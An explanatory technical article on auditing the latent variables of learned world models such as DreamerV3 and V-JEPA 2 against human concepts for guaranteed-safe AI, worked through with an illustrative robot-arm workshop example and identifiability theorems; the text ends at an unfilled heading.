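# Auditing the latent variables of learned world models against human concepts

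## World models, latent variables and the case for auditing them

A world model predicts how an environment's state will change, usually given an agent's actions. Engineers write some world models by hand, including ones for aircraft controllers and epidemics. A learned world model is a neural network that learns to make these predictions from data, often video, and stores its running estimate of the environment in internal numbers called latent variables. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to compare possible actions before taking one.

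Nobody assigns meanings to a world model's latent variables in advance. Training gives them whatever values make the predictions accurate, and a person who prints them sees a list of unlabelled decimals. This is a problem for anyone who wants to guarantee safety, because safety rules are about people, distances and injuries. Auditing the latent variables means finding out whether, and how reliably, anyone can match them to such concepts.

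The idea of a world model is several decades old. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) introduced the idea of learning behaviour from a model's predictions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber extended the approach to simple visual environments, with one network to compress images and another to predict what follows, according to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024). The term has since spread. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from a reward signal, it often means only a learned rule for the next state plus a reward predictor. Elsewhere it covers general-purpose simulators, and *What are AI 'world models'* (Chang, 2026) found little consensus on what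 a world model should look like.

### A robot arm in a workshop

For example, a robot arm might work on a bench in a workshop that people also use, while a ceiling camera films the room at ten images a second. A world model trained on video turns the footage into a latent state of 512 numbers. Given any sequence of arm commands, it predicts the next 20 latent states, which cover two seconds. A sequence of latent states predicted without new observations is called a rollout.

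The concept is "a person is within the arm's reach". The arm is 0.9 metres long, so the concept holds whenever any part of anyone's body is within 0.9 metres of the arm's base. A safety rule limits the speed of the arm's tip to 0.25 metres a second while a person is within reach, with at most one violation expected in 100,000 hours of work. All these numbers are illustrative.

The concept is a property of the true state, the actual physical state of the workshop, so an engineer could check it with a tape measure. The model has only the footage and the commands, and it must also predict what happens next, since a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres during one rollout.

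### From camera image to prediction

The part of the model that turns observations into a latent state is the encoder. One image is rarely enough for this: it does not show how fast somebody is walking, or that a colleague stepped behind a cabinet a moment ago. The encoder therefore draws on the history of observations $o$ and actions $a$. With $z_t$ for the latent state at time $t$, the survey's definition reads

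$$z_t \sim q_\theta(z_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The first expression is the encoder. The second contains the latent dynamics, which predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Here the second expression also predicts the next observation and a reward $r_t$. Feeding each predicted state back in produces a rollout.

DreamerV3, a system that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, shows how training works in practice. Its latent state has two parts, a recurrent memory $h_t$ and a sampled part $u_t$:

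$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad u_t \sim q_\phi(u_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat u_t \sim p_\phi(\hat u_t \mid h_t).$$

The memory $h_t$ updates first. The encoder then computes $u_t$ using the new image, while the dynamics predictor produces an estimate $\hat u_t$ without it. Other networks use $h_t$ and $u_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

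Three losses train all of this at once. A prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal. A dynamics loss pulls the guess towards the encoder's output. A representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's output towards the guess, making that output easier to predict. Without a limit, the last two losses could remove information from the latent state, because a constant state is perfectly predictable. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch each of them off once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

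None of these losses is specific to people. The information the latent state retains depends on how developers balance the terms, which they do to improve task performance. Hafner and colleagues note that complex 3D scenes contain details unnecessary for control, and that earlier models needed stronger pressure towards simplicity for these scenes than for games where single pixels matter. In the workshop, a hand at the edge of a 256-by-256 image might fill 400 of 65,536 pixels, or 0.6 per cent. A model could fail to encode the hand and still reconstruct the scene almost perfectly.

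DreamerV3 works well by its developers' standards. Given five images and a list of actions, it predicted 45 further frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot, and with one configuration it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. Its controller learns purely from predicted latent states, so it can take account of a nearby person only if those states contain some information about that person.

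### Other designs, and how far they had come by 2026

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, drop the reconstruction of images and predict in the space of representations. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder $E$ and a predictor $P$ on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and minimising

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1 .$$

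Here $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the full clip and $\Delta_y$ marks the missing patches. The target comes from a copy of the encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly moving average of the encoder's own. The stop-gradient "sg" keeps training from adjusting the target directly. Both measures help prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same representation and the error falls to zero.

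V-JEPA 2 is also the real system most similar to the workshop model. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of robot video. This predictor also took the robot's actions as input. The resulting model controlled Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. Using a single camera, it picked up and placed objects by planning towards images of the goal. Assran and colleagues see an advantage in how the approach concentrates on predictable aspects of a scene and ignores details such as the position of each blade of grass. This could also be a disadvantage for safety, since a person's next movement may be among the less predictable things in a workshop.

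Discrete-token models convert each image into a short sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and typically use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next symbols. An auditor then examines combinations of symbols instead of continuous quantities. These models are not strictly separate from other types, because DreamerV3 also samples its $u_t$ from discrete categories.

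Interactive video generators produce the images themselves. The technology site The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generated each frame from up to a minute of earlier footage. Much of what such a system carries forward is its own recent footage, so an auditor has more data to examine than with a vector of 512 numbers.

These systems improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. DreamerV3 had learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game. In September 2025 its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to do so from recorded data alone (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), which matters for robots that cannot safely learn by trial and error. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a robot controller on a frozen encoder from the V-JEPA family and trains the controller jointly to predict future latent states and choose actions. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, October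 2026) reports a JEPA that improved on earlier JEPAs in visual planning, raising the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on contact-rich tasks and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long-horizon tasks.

Later that month Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, which adds sound and more advanced physics and is steered by Gemini language models. The limitations listed on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page include a limit of about a minute of continuous interaction, difficulty with interactions among several independent agents, and object permanence that can drift as a simulation runs. In the workshop, such drift could mean that the prediction no longer includes the colleague behind the cabinet.

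### What guaranteed-safe AI needs from a world model

The demand for readable latent variables comes largely from guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot give high assurance that none remain, especially once conditions differ from those of the tests. They propose instead to give AI systems a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

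The formal version shows where latent variables enter. Let $S$ be the set of world states, $A$ the actions and $O$ the observations. A policy $\pi$ chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

which takes a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set because some uncertainty does not come with odds attached. A specification $\psi$ gives every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. For the workshop, $\psi$ could be the probability of breaking the speed rule in an hour of work, and the permissible range anything up to one in 100,000.

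The specification applies to the policy and the model, not to the workshop itself, so "person" and "reach" must be definable on $S$. This is easy in a hand-written model, where $S$ contains a variable for the distance to the nearest person. In the learned model, $S$ is the space of 512 unlabelled numbers, and the rule cannot be written down until someone shows which function of them represents that distance.

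A verifier can check some rules without any world model. "Never command a speed above 0.25 metres a second", for example, concerns only the controller's output, but it would make the arm slow even when the room is empty. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish such input-output specifications from ones that relate inputs to outcomes, and harm to a person is an outcome. In the definition they sketch, an event causes harm, roughly, if it brings about an outcome worse than a default level of wellbeing and some alternative event would have brought about a better one. Applying this definition to a blow from the arm requires a model that has a variable for the person's condition and can be used to work out what would have happened if the arm had stopped.

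Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to do this without a model that predicts human behaviour, which would be very hard to build. The world model can allow a set of possible behaviours for each human, and the verifier then checks every one. The workshop model could, for example, let people walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. The state must still record where each person is. In their brief example of a household robot, the specification requires that no harm come to humans, while the entry for the world model lists home layouts, tasks and the robot's constraints. A working version would also have to represent the people in the home.

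A proof relative to a model is also only as reliable as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If each camera image is a step and $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, the bound falls to about 0.94 after one minute of operation (600 images). The workshop rule, with its 100,000 hours, would require a far better model or a less crude argument.

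### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, and rank specifications and verifiers on similar scales. Levels 2 and 3 of the world-modelling scale rely on probabilistic causal models, which represent which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, so that one can calculate the effect of an intervention. The workshop versions below are illustrative.

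| Level | World model | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on footage, with no separate model |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The video model with its 512 numbers |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A network that proposes causal models of the workshop and rates a safety engineer's own model as plausible |
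| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An explicit model with each person's position and speed, every part of which engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Simplified arm mechanics, with a proof that they cover everything the physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | A limit on commanded speed that holds whatever happens in the room |

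A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its own machinery and weaker ones of the people around it.

The black-box simulator at level 1 does not meet the framework's requirements, even if its predictions are excellent. A guaranteed-safe system must model every future effect that matters to the specification, and nobody can check whether it does when the variables are unlabelled. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to audit the relevant aspects of the model or monitor them at run time, and they warn that machine-learned models are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. An engineer could monitor the simulator by comparing its predicted images with the camera's, which would catch some failures after the fact but would not give the verifier a definition of "person". Running a person detector on the predicted images would supply one, but the proof would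 then depend on a second black box.

An alternative is to inspect the controller directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this might work but suspect that the world model will often be simpler than the controller, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They leave the question to experiment. The analogy fits a compact, explicit model better than V-JEPA 2, whose encoder alone has up to a billion parameters. This is one reason some researchers prefer world models written as code.

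For models that are already neural networks, an audit can supply part of what level 1 lacks. If it shows that some function of the 512 numbers tracks the distance between the arm's base and the nearest person, the speed rule can at least be stated in terms of that function. The dynamics would still be a black box, and the model would remain well short of level 3.

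## Stating what an audit has to show

An auditor needs claims about measurable quantities, each with a stated error beyond which the claim fails. Engineers sometimes say that a world model "understands people", but nobody can audit that claim because no measurement could show it to be wrong.

A concept is a function $c(s)$ of the true state $s$. In the workshop, let $c(s)$ be the distance from the arm's base to the nearest part of anyone's body, so that "a person is within reach" means $c(s) \le 0.9$ metres. A readout is a function $q(z)$ of the latent state $z$ that should return the same value as $c(s)$. Anyone with access to the model can compute $q(z)$, but finding $c(s)$ requires a measurement in the room.

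### Four claims

An audit has to establish four claims, each of which can fail while others hold: that the latent state contains information about the concept, that the readout matches the concept, that this match still holds in the states the model predicts, and that the concept is what the specification means.

The latent state contains the information about a concept $c$ if any two situations with the same $z$ also have the same $c(s)$. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that equal latent states must mean equal true states. If an audit covers only one concept, such as whether a person is present, the latent state can omit the colour of the walls, but it must not be the same 512 numbers for an empty room and for a room with somebody crouching beside the arm.

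A failed readout does not show whether the information is missing. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained a separate network to estimate these properties directly from the sensor data. It scored 0.78 for stiffness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With a linear readout, a world model that received touch data but did not have to predict them scored −0.01, while one that also predicted the touch and finger-motion data scored 0.50. The sensor data therefore contained the information, but the world model that did not predict touch failed to store it in a form that a linear readout could use.

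The readout matches the concept if

$$|q(z) - c(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in a domain } D.$$

A successful match also shows that the information is present. The domain lists the situations the claim covers, and how small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on what the reading is used for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a formal version called a perception contract, which assigns a set of permitted outputs to each true state. The perception system must produce an output in that set, and the controller must stay safe whichever permitted output it receives. If the workshop controller slows the arm at any reading up to 1.0 metre, an error of 0.10 metres is tolerable. With an error of 0.20 metres, someone 0.9 metres away could produce a reading of 1.1, and the arm would keep its speed.

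In practice, researchers check on data whether a perception system keeps to its contract. These tests can support the claim that the contract holds "for every $s$", but they can't prove it. Miao and colleagues used a learned contract to correct a simulated car's perception in 45 scenarios that had ended in safety violations. The correction prevented the violations in 33 scenarios, and the team suggests that breaches of the contract may explain the other 12.

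The match survives prediction if the readout also works on predicted latent states $\hat z$, up to a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$|q(\hat z_{t+k}) - c(s_{t+k})| \le \varepsilon_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, H.$$

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express a related requirement as $\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$, where $\hat f$ is the latent dynamics. Predicting a step in latent space must give the same result as letting the real environment change and then encoding it. They used a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart to show why testing current states is not enough. When they used the exact physical state as the latent state and added noise only to the dynamics, readouts of the current state stayed perfect while the rollouts deteriorated.

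Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, shows how to budget for such errors in systems that conserve energy. After $n$ steps the energy error is at most

$$\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_{\text{readout}} + n\,\delta,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ comes from encoding the first observation and $\delta$ is the largest drift per step. Wang computes the energy from decoded physical coordinates, because a model can hold some internal quantity constant while the true energy drifts. The workshop audit should likewise compare predictions with measured distances. It can borrow the form of this budget but not the proof, since nothing conserves a person's distance from a robot.

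A model can also store a concept without using it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes this point about physical quantities in general, and Tan and colleagues found an example. They trained one model with extra targets that made drag almost perfectly readable, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. A linear readout recovered drag much less well from another of their models, but that model's predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

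The latent state cannot establish that $c(s)$ is what the specification means. Suppose the speed rule's writers wanted to protect anyone the arm could strike before slowing down. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives a formula for separation distances, $S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$, with $K$ set at 2 metres a second for hands and arms. If $T$, the system's response time, is 0.4 seconds, the first term alone is 0.8 metres. A threshold of 0.9 metres from the base would then be too small, however accurate the readout. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* says it is challenging to get from a system's safety requirement to specific requirements for a learned component, and finds that published work rarely justifies this step.

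### A definition of learning a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a general definition that covers the first two claims. They use "world model" for a simplified picture of the world inside a network, whereas here the term means the whole predictor. A world $W$ produces data $X$ through an observation function $\alpha$. The network computes an internal state $Z$ from the data with a function $f_1$, and an output $Y$ from $Z$ with a function $f_2$. Two more functions lead into a simplified space $M$: $\varphi_1$ starts from the world and $g$ starts from the internal state. The internal state contains the world model $M$ if, for every state $w$ of the world,

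$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

Going from the world to $M$ directly must give the same answer as going through the camera and the network. In the workshop, $\varphi_1$ is the concept $c$ and $g$ is the readout $q$. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation instead of strict equality, but they require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for $g$ and functions a person can understand for $\varphi_1$. Without this requirement, one could pick any $g$ and call its output a model of the world.

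Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw data gives the same result. If everyone in the workshop wore an orange vest and nothing else was orange, a weighted sum of pixel colours near the arm might already track proximity, and finding the concept in $z$ would reveal little about the network. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function of the output gives the same result. This excludes a network trained to report distances, which must represent them somewhere.

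A world model is "causal" if it determines some varying aspect of the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. A "local" world model satisfies the definition only for a subset of world states, which corresponds to the domain $D$.

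An auditor does not need all of these conditions. A model that explicitly outputs distances fails the test for emergence, but those outputs make it easier to audit. The causal condition matters more, because a stored distance that has no effect on the predictions cannot make them safer. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a model can satisfy their definition and still predict badly where a person will be after the arm moves.

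### How simple the readout has to be

Auditors can require different degrees of match between latent variables and a concept, depending on their purpose. The workshop entries are illustrative.

| Grade | In the workshop | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable function | A large network turns all 512 numbers into a distance | Monitoring, if tests cover the domain |
| A linear direction | A weighted sum of the 512 numbers gives the distance | Monitoring, and a rule that is easier for a verifier to handle |
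| A block | 32 of the numbers describe one person and nothing else | Tracking or replacing one person |
| One variable | A single number changes with the distance and with nothing else | Changing the distance while other factors stay fixed |

An auditor can easily mistake a concept encoded along a linear direction for one encoded in a single variable. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe a representation in which every variable is an equal mixture of all the true factors. A linear readout recovers each factor perfectly, but the representation gets the lowest possible score for separating them. They also show that a readout's error depends on its capacity, so a reported accuracy means little unless the auditor also states that capacity.

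If the map from latent variables to concepts can be arbitrarily complex, a good match may reveal almost nothing about the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a stricter kind of match, in which changes to a network's internal state must have the same effects as changes to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match on a language task using untrained, randomly initialised models. This is a serious objection to claims about how a model works, but a less serious one for monitoring, where a person detector that passes its tests still works even if its readout is complicated.

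Editing is more demanding. To see what the model predicts when a person is half a metre closer, an engineer might push the latent state $z$ along the direction that best reads the distance, but this can change other things. Suppose one latent variable is proximity plus brightness, $z_1 = p + b$, and another is brightness alone, $z_2 = b$. The best readout of proximity is $z_1 - z_2$. Pushing along this direction by adding 1 to $z_1$ and subtracting 1 from $z_2$ raises proximity by 2 but also darkens the room by 1. The correct edit changes only $z_1$.

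Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and editing concepts in three language models. They tested a range of directions, from the plain difference between the class averages to one adjusted for variation within each class, and held the side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for editing were closer to the plain difference than those that worked best for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It is an open question whether the same holds in world models, but an auditor should test edits separately from readings.

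### When two different models count as the same

Two training runs can produce models that make identical predictions with different latent variables. Let $T$ be an invertible function that converts the first model's latent states into the second's, and let the second model have dynamics $T \circ \hat f_a \circ T^{-1}$ for each action $a$. The readout $q \circ T^{-1}$ then returns the same distances for the second model as $q$ does for the first, at every step of every rollout. Because latent variables can differ in ways like this, *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that physically meaningful readouts matter more than a physical name for every latent coordinate.

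Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, turn this into a standard for how much of a model the data should determine. Under strong identifiability, two candidate models that give the observed data the same distribution must be identical. They consider this rarely the right target and propose identifiability up to an equivalence $\sim$ that preserves meaning. For any two candidate models $m$ and $m'$, it requires

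$$m \sim m' \quad \text{whenever} \quad P_m = P_{m'},$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution that model $m$ gives the observed data. In their example a robot faces a red block and a blue block, and two models store the blocks in opposite slots. After a consistent relabelling, which must also cover the actions that affect each block, the models make the same predictions and decisions.

Kori and Russo list the permissible changes for each part of a model. For example, blocks that describe objects may swap places, and some latent variables may be rescaled or linearly mixed. Transitions and utilities must still agree once the latent states are aligned. They recommend the weakest equivalence that preserves the intended prediction, intervention or decision. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments. Identifiability theorems provide the assumptions under which data can meet such a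 standard.

The workshop's speed rule depends only on the nearest person, so it doesn't matter if two people swap blocks between training runs. A rule that exempted a trained technician would need an equivalence that keeps track of who is who. In either case, an engineer who retrains the model must refit and retest the readout $q$, since the old one may read the wrong numbers.

### The workshop claim in full

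In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues worked through a similar case at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. Ceiling cameras watch a robot arm, which must stop when software detects a person. They aimed for fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour. On a test set that included difficult cases, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25 per cent. They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would be enough if the errors were independent, because $0.2518^9 < 10^{-5}$.

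That condition is hard to meet, as they acknowledge, because a detector that misses somebody bending to tie a shoe will probably miss them in the next frame too. The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour, although an hour at ten frames a second contains 4,000 groups of nine frames.

The workshop claim therefore counts approaches instead of frames. An approach begins when a person comes within 3 metres of the arm's base and ends when they leave that zone. The speed limits below come from Kurzidem and colleagues, and the other numbers are illustrative.

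| Part of the claim | Stated value |
|---|---|
| Concept | Distance from the arm's base to the nearest part of anyone's body; the engineer responsible for the speed rule confirms that 0.9 metres is the right threshold |
| Domain | This workshop in normal lighting, with up to three people who stand, crouch or carry boxes, walk at up to 1.6 metres a second and move their limbs at up to 2 metres a second; the camera has seen each of them within the last second |
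| Readout | A network with one hidden layer of 64 units, fixed before testing |
| Current error | The reading exceeds the true distance by at most 0.10 metres |
| Horizon and predicted error | For each step $k$ up to 20 (two seconds), the lowest reading among 100 sampled rollouts exceeds the true distance by at most $0.10 + 0.01k$ metres |
| Failure rate | At most one approach in 1,000 breaks either error limit, with 95 per cent confidence |
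| False alarms | With nobody within 5 metres, the lowest predicted reading falls below 1.2 metres at most 1 per cent of the time |
| Labels | Depth scanners that the model does not use, accurate to 0.02 metres |

The error limits apply only to overestimates, because an overestimate could keep the arm moving fast near a person. A readout that always returned zero would meet these limits, so there is also a limit on false alarms. The claim uses many sampled rollouts because the current state does not determine where a person will walk.

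The labels have errors too. If the scanners are accurate to 0.02 metres, the measured overestimate must stay below 0.08 metres to support a limit of 0.10. Kurzidem and colleagues had people draw boxes around workers in the images, which works for testing detection but doesn't give a distance. They also found that a detector can miss people in unusual clothing, such as a fire-protection suit. If the workshop's tests include nobody dressed that way, the domain should exclude such clothing, and the arm needs another safeguard for anyone wearing it.

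About 3,000 independent approaches without a failure would support the stated failure rate. That test is feasible, but the speed rule is far stricter. At ten approaches an hour, the arm would make a million approaches in 100,000 hours, and the stated rate would allow 1,000 of them to exceed an error limit. Many of those errors would be harmless because the arm was already moving slowly, but the rule permits only one violation in those 100,000 hours.

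## Why prediction alone does not determine the latent variables

Several mathematical results show that accurate prediction cannot guarantee that a model learns one latent variable for the nearest person's distance, another for the lighting and so on, however much footage it has seen. With such a guarantee, an auditor could avoid most of the measuring and would only have to find the right variable and label it.

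Prediction alone does not make the latent variables identifiable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution and displays heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the distribution's mean to its standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

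### Distance and lighting, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose only the nearest person's distance and the lighting vary in the workshop footage. Distance averages 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and lighting averages 500 lux with a standard deviation of 100 lux (illustrative numbers again). Let $z_1$ be the distance and $z_2$ the lighting, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and assume they are independent standard Gaussians. A function $g$ turns them into an image, $x = g(z_1, z_2)$.

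A second model stores two different variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{-z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees, so it preserves lengths: $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on that sum,

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard Gaussians too. The second model reverses the rotation before it produces an image:

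$$x = g\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt 2},\ \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

It generates every image with the same probability as the first model, so no amount of footage can favour either one.

The difference matters to anyone who reads a single variable. When a person stands 3 metres away in average light, all four variables are zero. If the person then comes a metre closer while the lights brighten by 100 lux, $(z_1, z_2)$ becomes $(-1, 1)$ and $(u_1, u_2)$ becomes $(0, 1.41)$. A monitor that treated $u_1$ as the distance would register no change in distance. Over the whole footage, $u_1$ alone accounts for half of the variance in distance.

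Statisticians have known this problem for decades as "factor rotation" in factor analysis. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates it with portraits, where one rotated variable is 0.75 times the angle of the face plus 0.25 times skin brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. The rotated variables reconstruct the portraits just as well, but none of them has a meaning of its own. Edits to such variables can also have side effects. In an example from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), a household robot's correction to the position of a cup can also shift a nearby knife.

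### Why other distributions do not help

The rotation works because a cloud of Gaussian points looks the same from every angle. Most other distributions lack this symmetry, so the hidden variables in simple mixtures of them can be recovered. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of independent hidden variables, as when each of several microphones records a mix of the same voices. If at most one of the hidden variables is Gaussian, ICA recovers them all, up to their order and scale.

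Camera images are not weighted sums of distance and lighting, because a person who moves covers different pixels. For such nonlinear mixtures, ICA has no unique solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised slightly in 1999. Given any two observed quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

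$$y = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels, we can define $y$ as the fraction of images with the same value of $x_1$ that have a darker second pixel. For every value of $x_1$, $y$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$, and the pair $(x_1, y)$ still determines both pixels. The brightness of one pixel therefore passes the independence test for a hidden variable, even though it depends on both the lighting and where people stand. The same construction works with almost any function of the pixels in place of $x_1$.

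*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the construction produces independent variables even when the true ones are correlated. So for images sampled independently of one another, no assumption about the distribution of the latent variables is enough by itself to determine them.

### The impossibility theorem

The best-known version of the result is a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), which first circulated in 2018. It concerns disentangled representations, in which a change in one true factor changes only one learned variable. Let there be $d > 1$ independent latent variables with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that

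$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

Under the first condition, every new variable changes when any one of the old variables does. Under the second, the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

The proof converts the variables to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back. The table shows these steps for one person at two light levels. Distance is now spread evenly between 1 and 5 metres and lighting between 300 and 700 lux, so neither is Gaussian.

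| Step | Person at 2 m, 500 lux | Same person, 600 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each value by its rank between 0 and 1 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Take the standard Gaussian value with that rank | −0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.67 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | −0.48, 0.48 | 0, 0.95 |
| Convert back to ranks | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.83 |
| Convert back to the original units | 2.27 m, 573 lux | 3.00 m, 632 lux |

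When somebody turns up the lights, the new "distance" rises from 2.27 to 3.00 metres, although the person hasn't moved. Yet over the whole footage, the new variables are still independent and spread evenly over the same ranges. With more than two variables, any rotation or reflection matrix without zero entries works. Locatello and colleagues use $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of length one, and varying $v$ gives the infinite family.

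Two models of the workshop follow from this. One samples a distance and a lighting level and renders an image. The other samples the mixed variables, applies $f^{-1}$ and renders the result with the same renderer. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a learning method trained only on images must return the same representation in both cases, however much data it has. If that representation separates the variables of one model, it mixes those of the other.

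### Predicting the next state

The theorem is about separate images, whereas a world model learns from sequences and actions. Sequences contain more information, but a low prediction error still does not determine the latent variables. Two models can make identical predictions even though their latent states differ by an invertible recoding. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) points out that one model's dynamics may then be far more complicated to write down than the other's.

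Developers of these models often force the latent state to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, to prevent collapse. This excludes many recodings but not rotations. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study models with linear dynamics, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \text{noise}$, and show that for every rotation $Q$ the predictor

$$F_Q(y, a) = QAQ^\top y + QBa$$

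attains the same minimum error on the rotated states.

In a version of the workshop example without actions, distance keeps 40 per cent of its deviation from the average at each step, and lighting keeps 60 per cent. The best predictor then has an expected squared error of 0.84 for distance and 0.64 for lighting, or 1.48 in total. After the 45-degree rotation, the best prediction of the next $u_1$ is $0.5u_1 + 0.1u_2$, and the best prediction of the next $u_2$ is $0.1u_1 + 0.5u_2$. Each has an expected squared error of 0.74, so the total is still 1.48.

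An auditor who knew that distance and lighting evolve separately could reject the rotated model because of the two terms with a coefficient of 0.1. But that knowledge is an extra assumption that the training loss does not supply. The assumption would not help if both variables kept the same share of their deviation, because the two terms would then be zero.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

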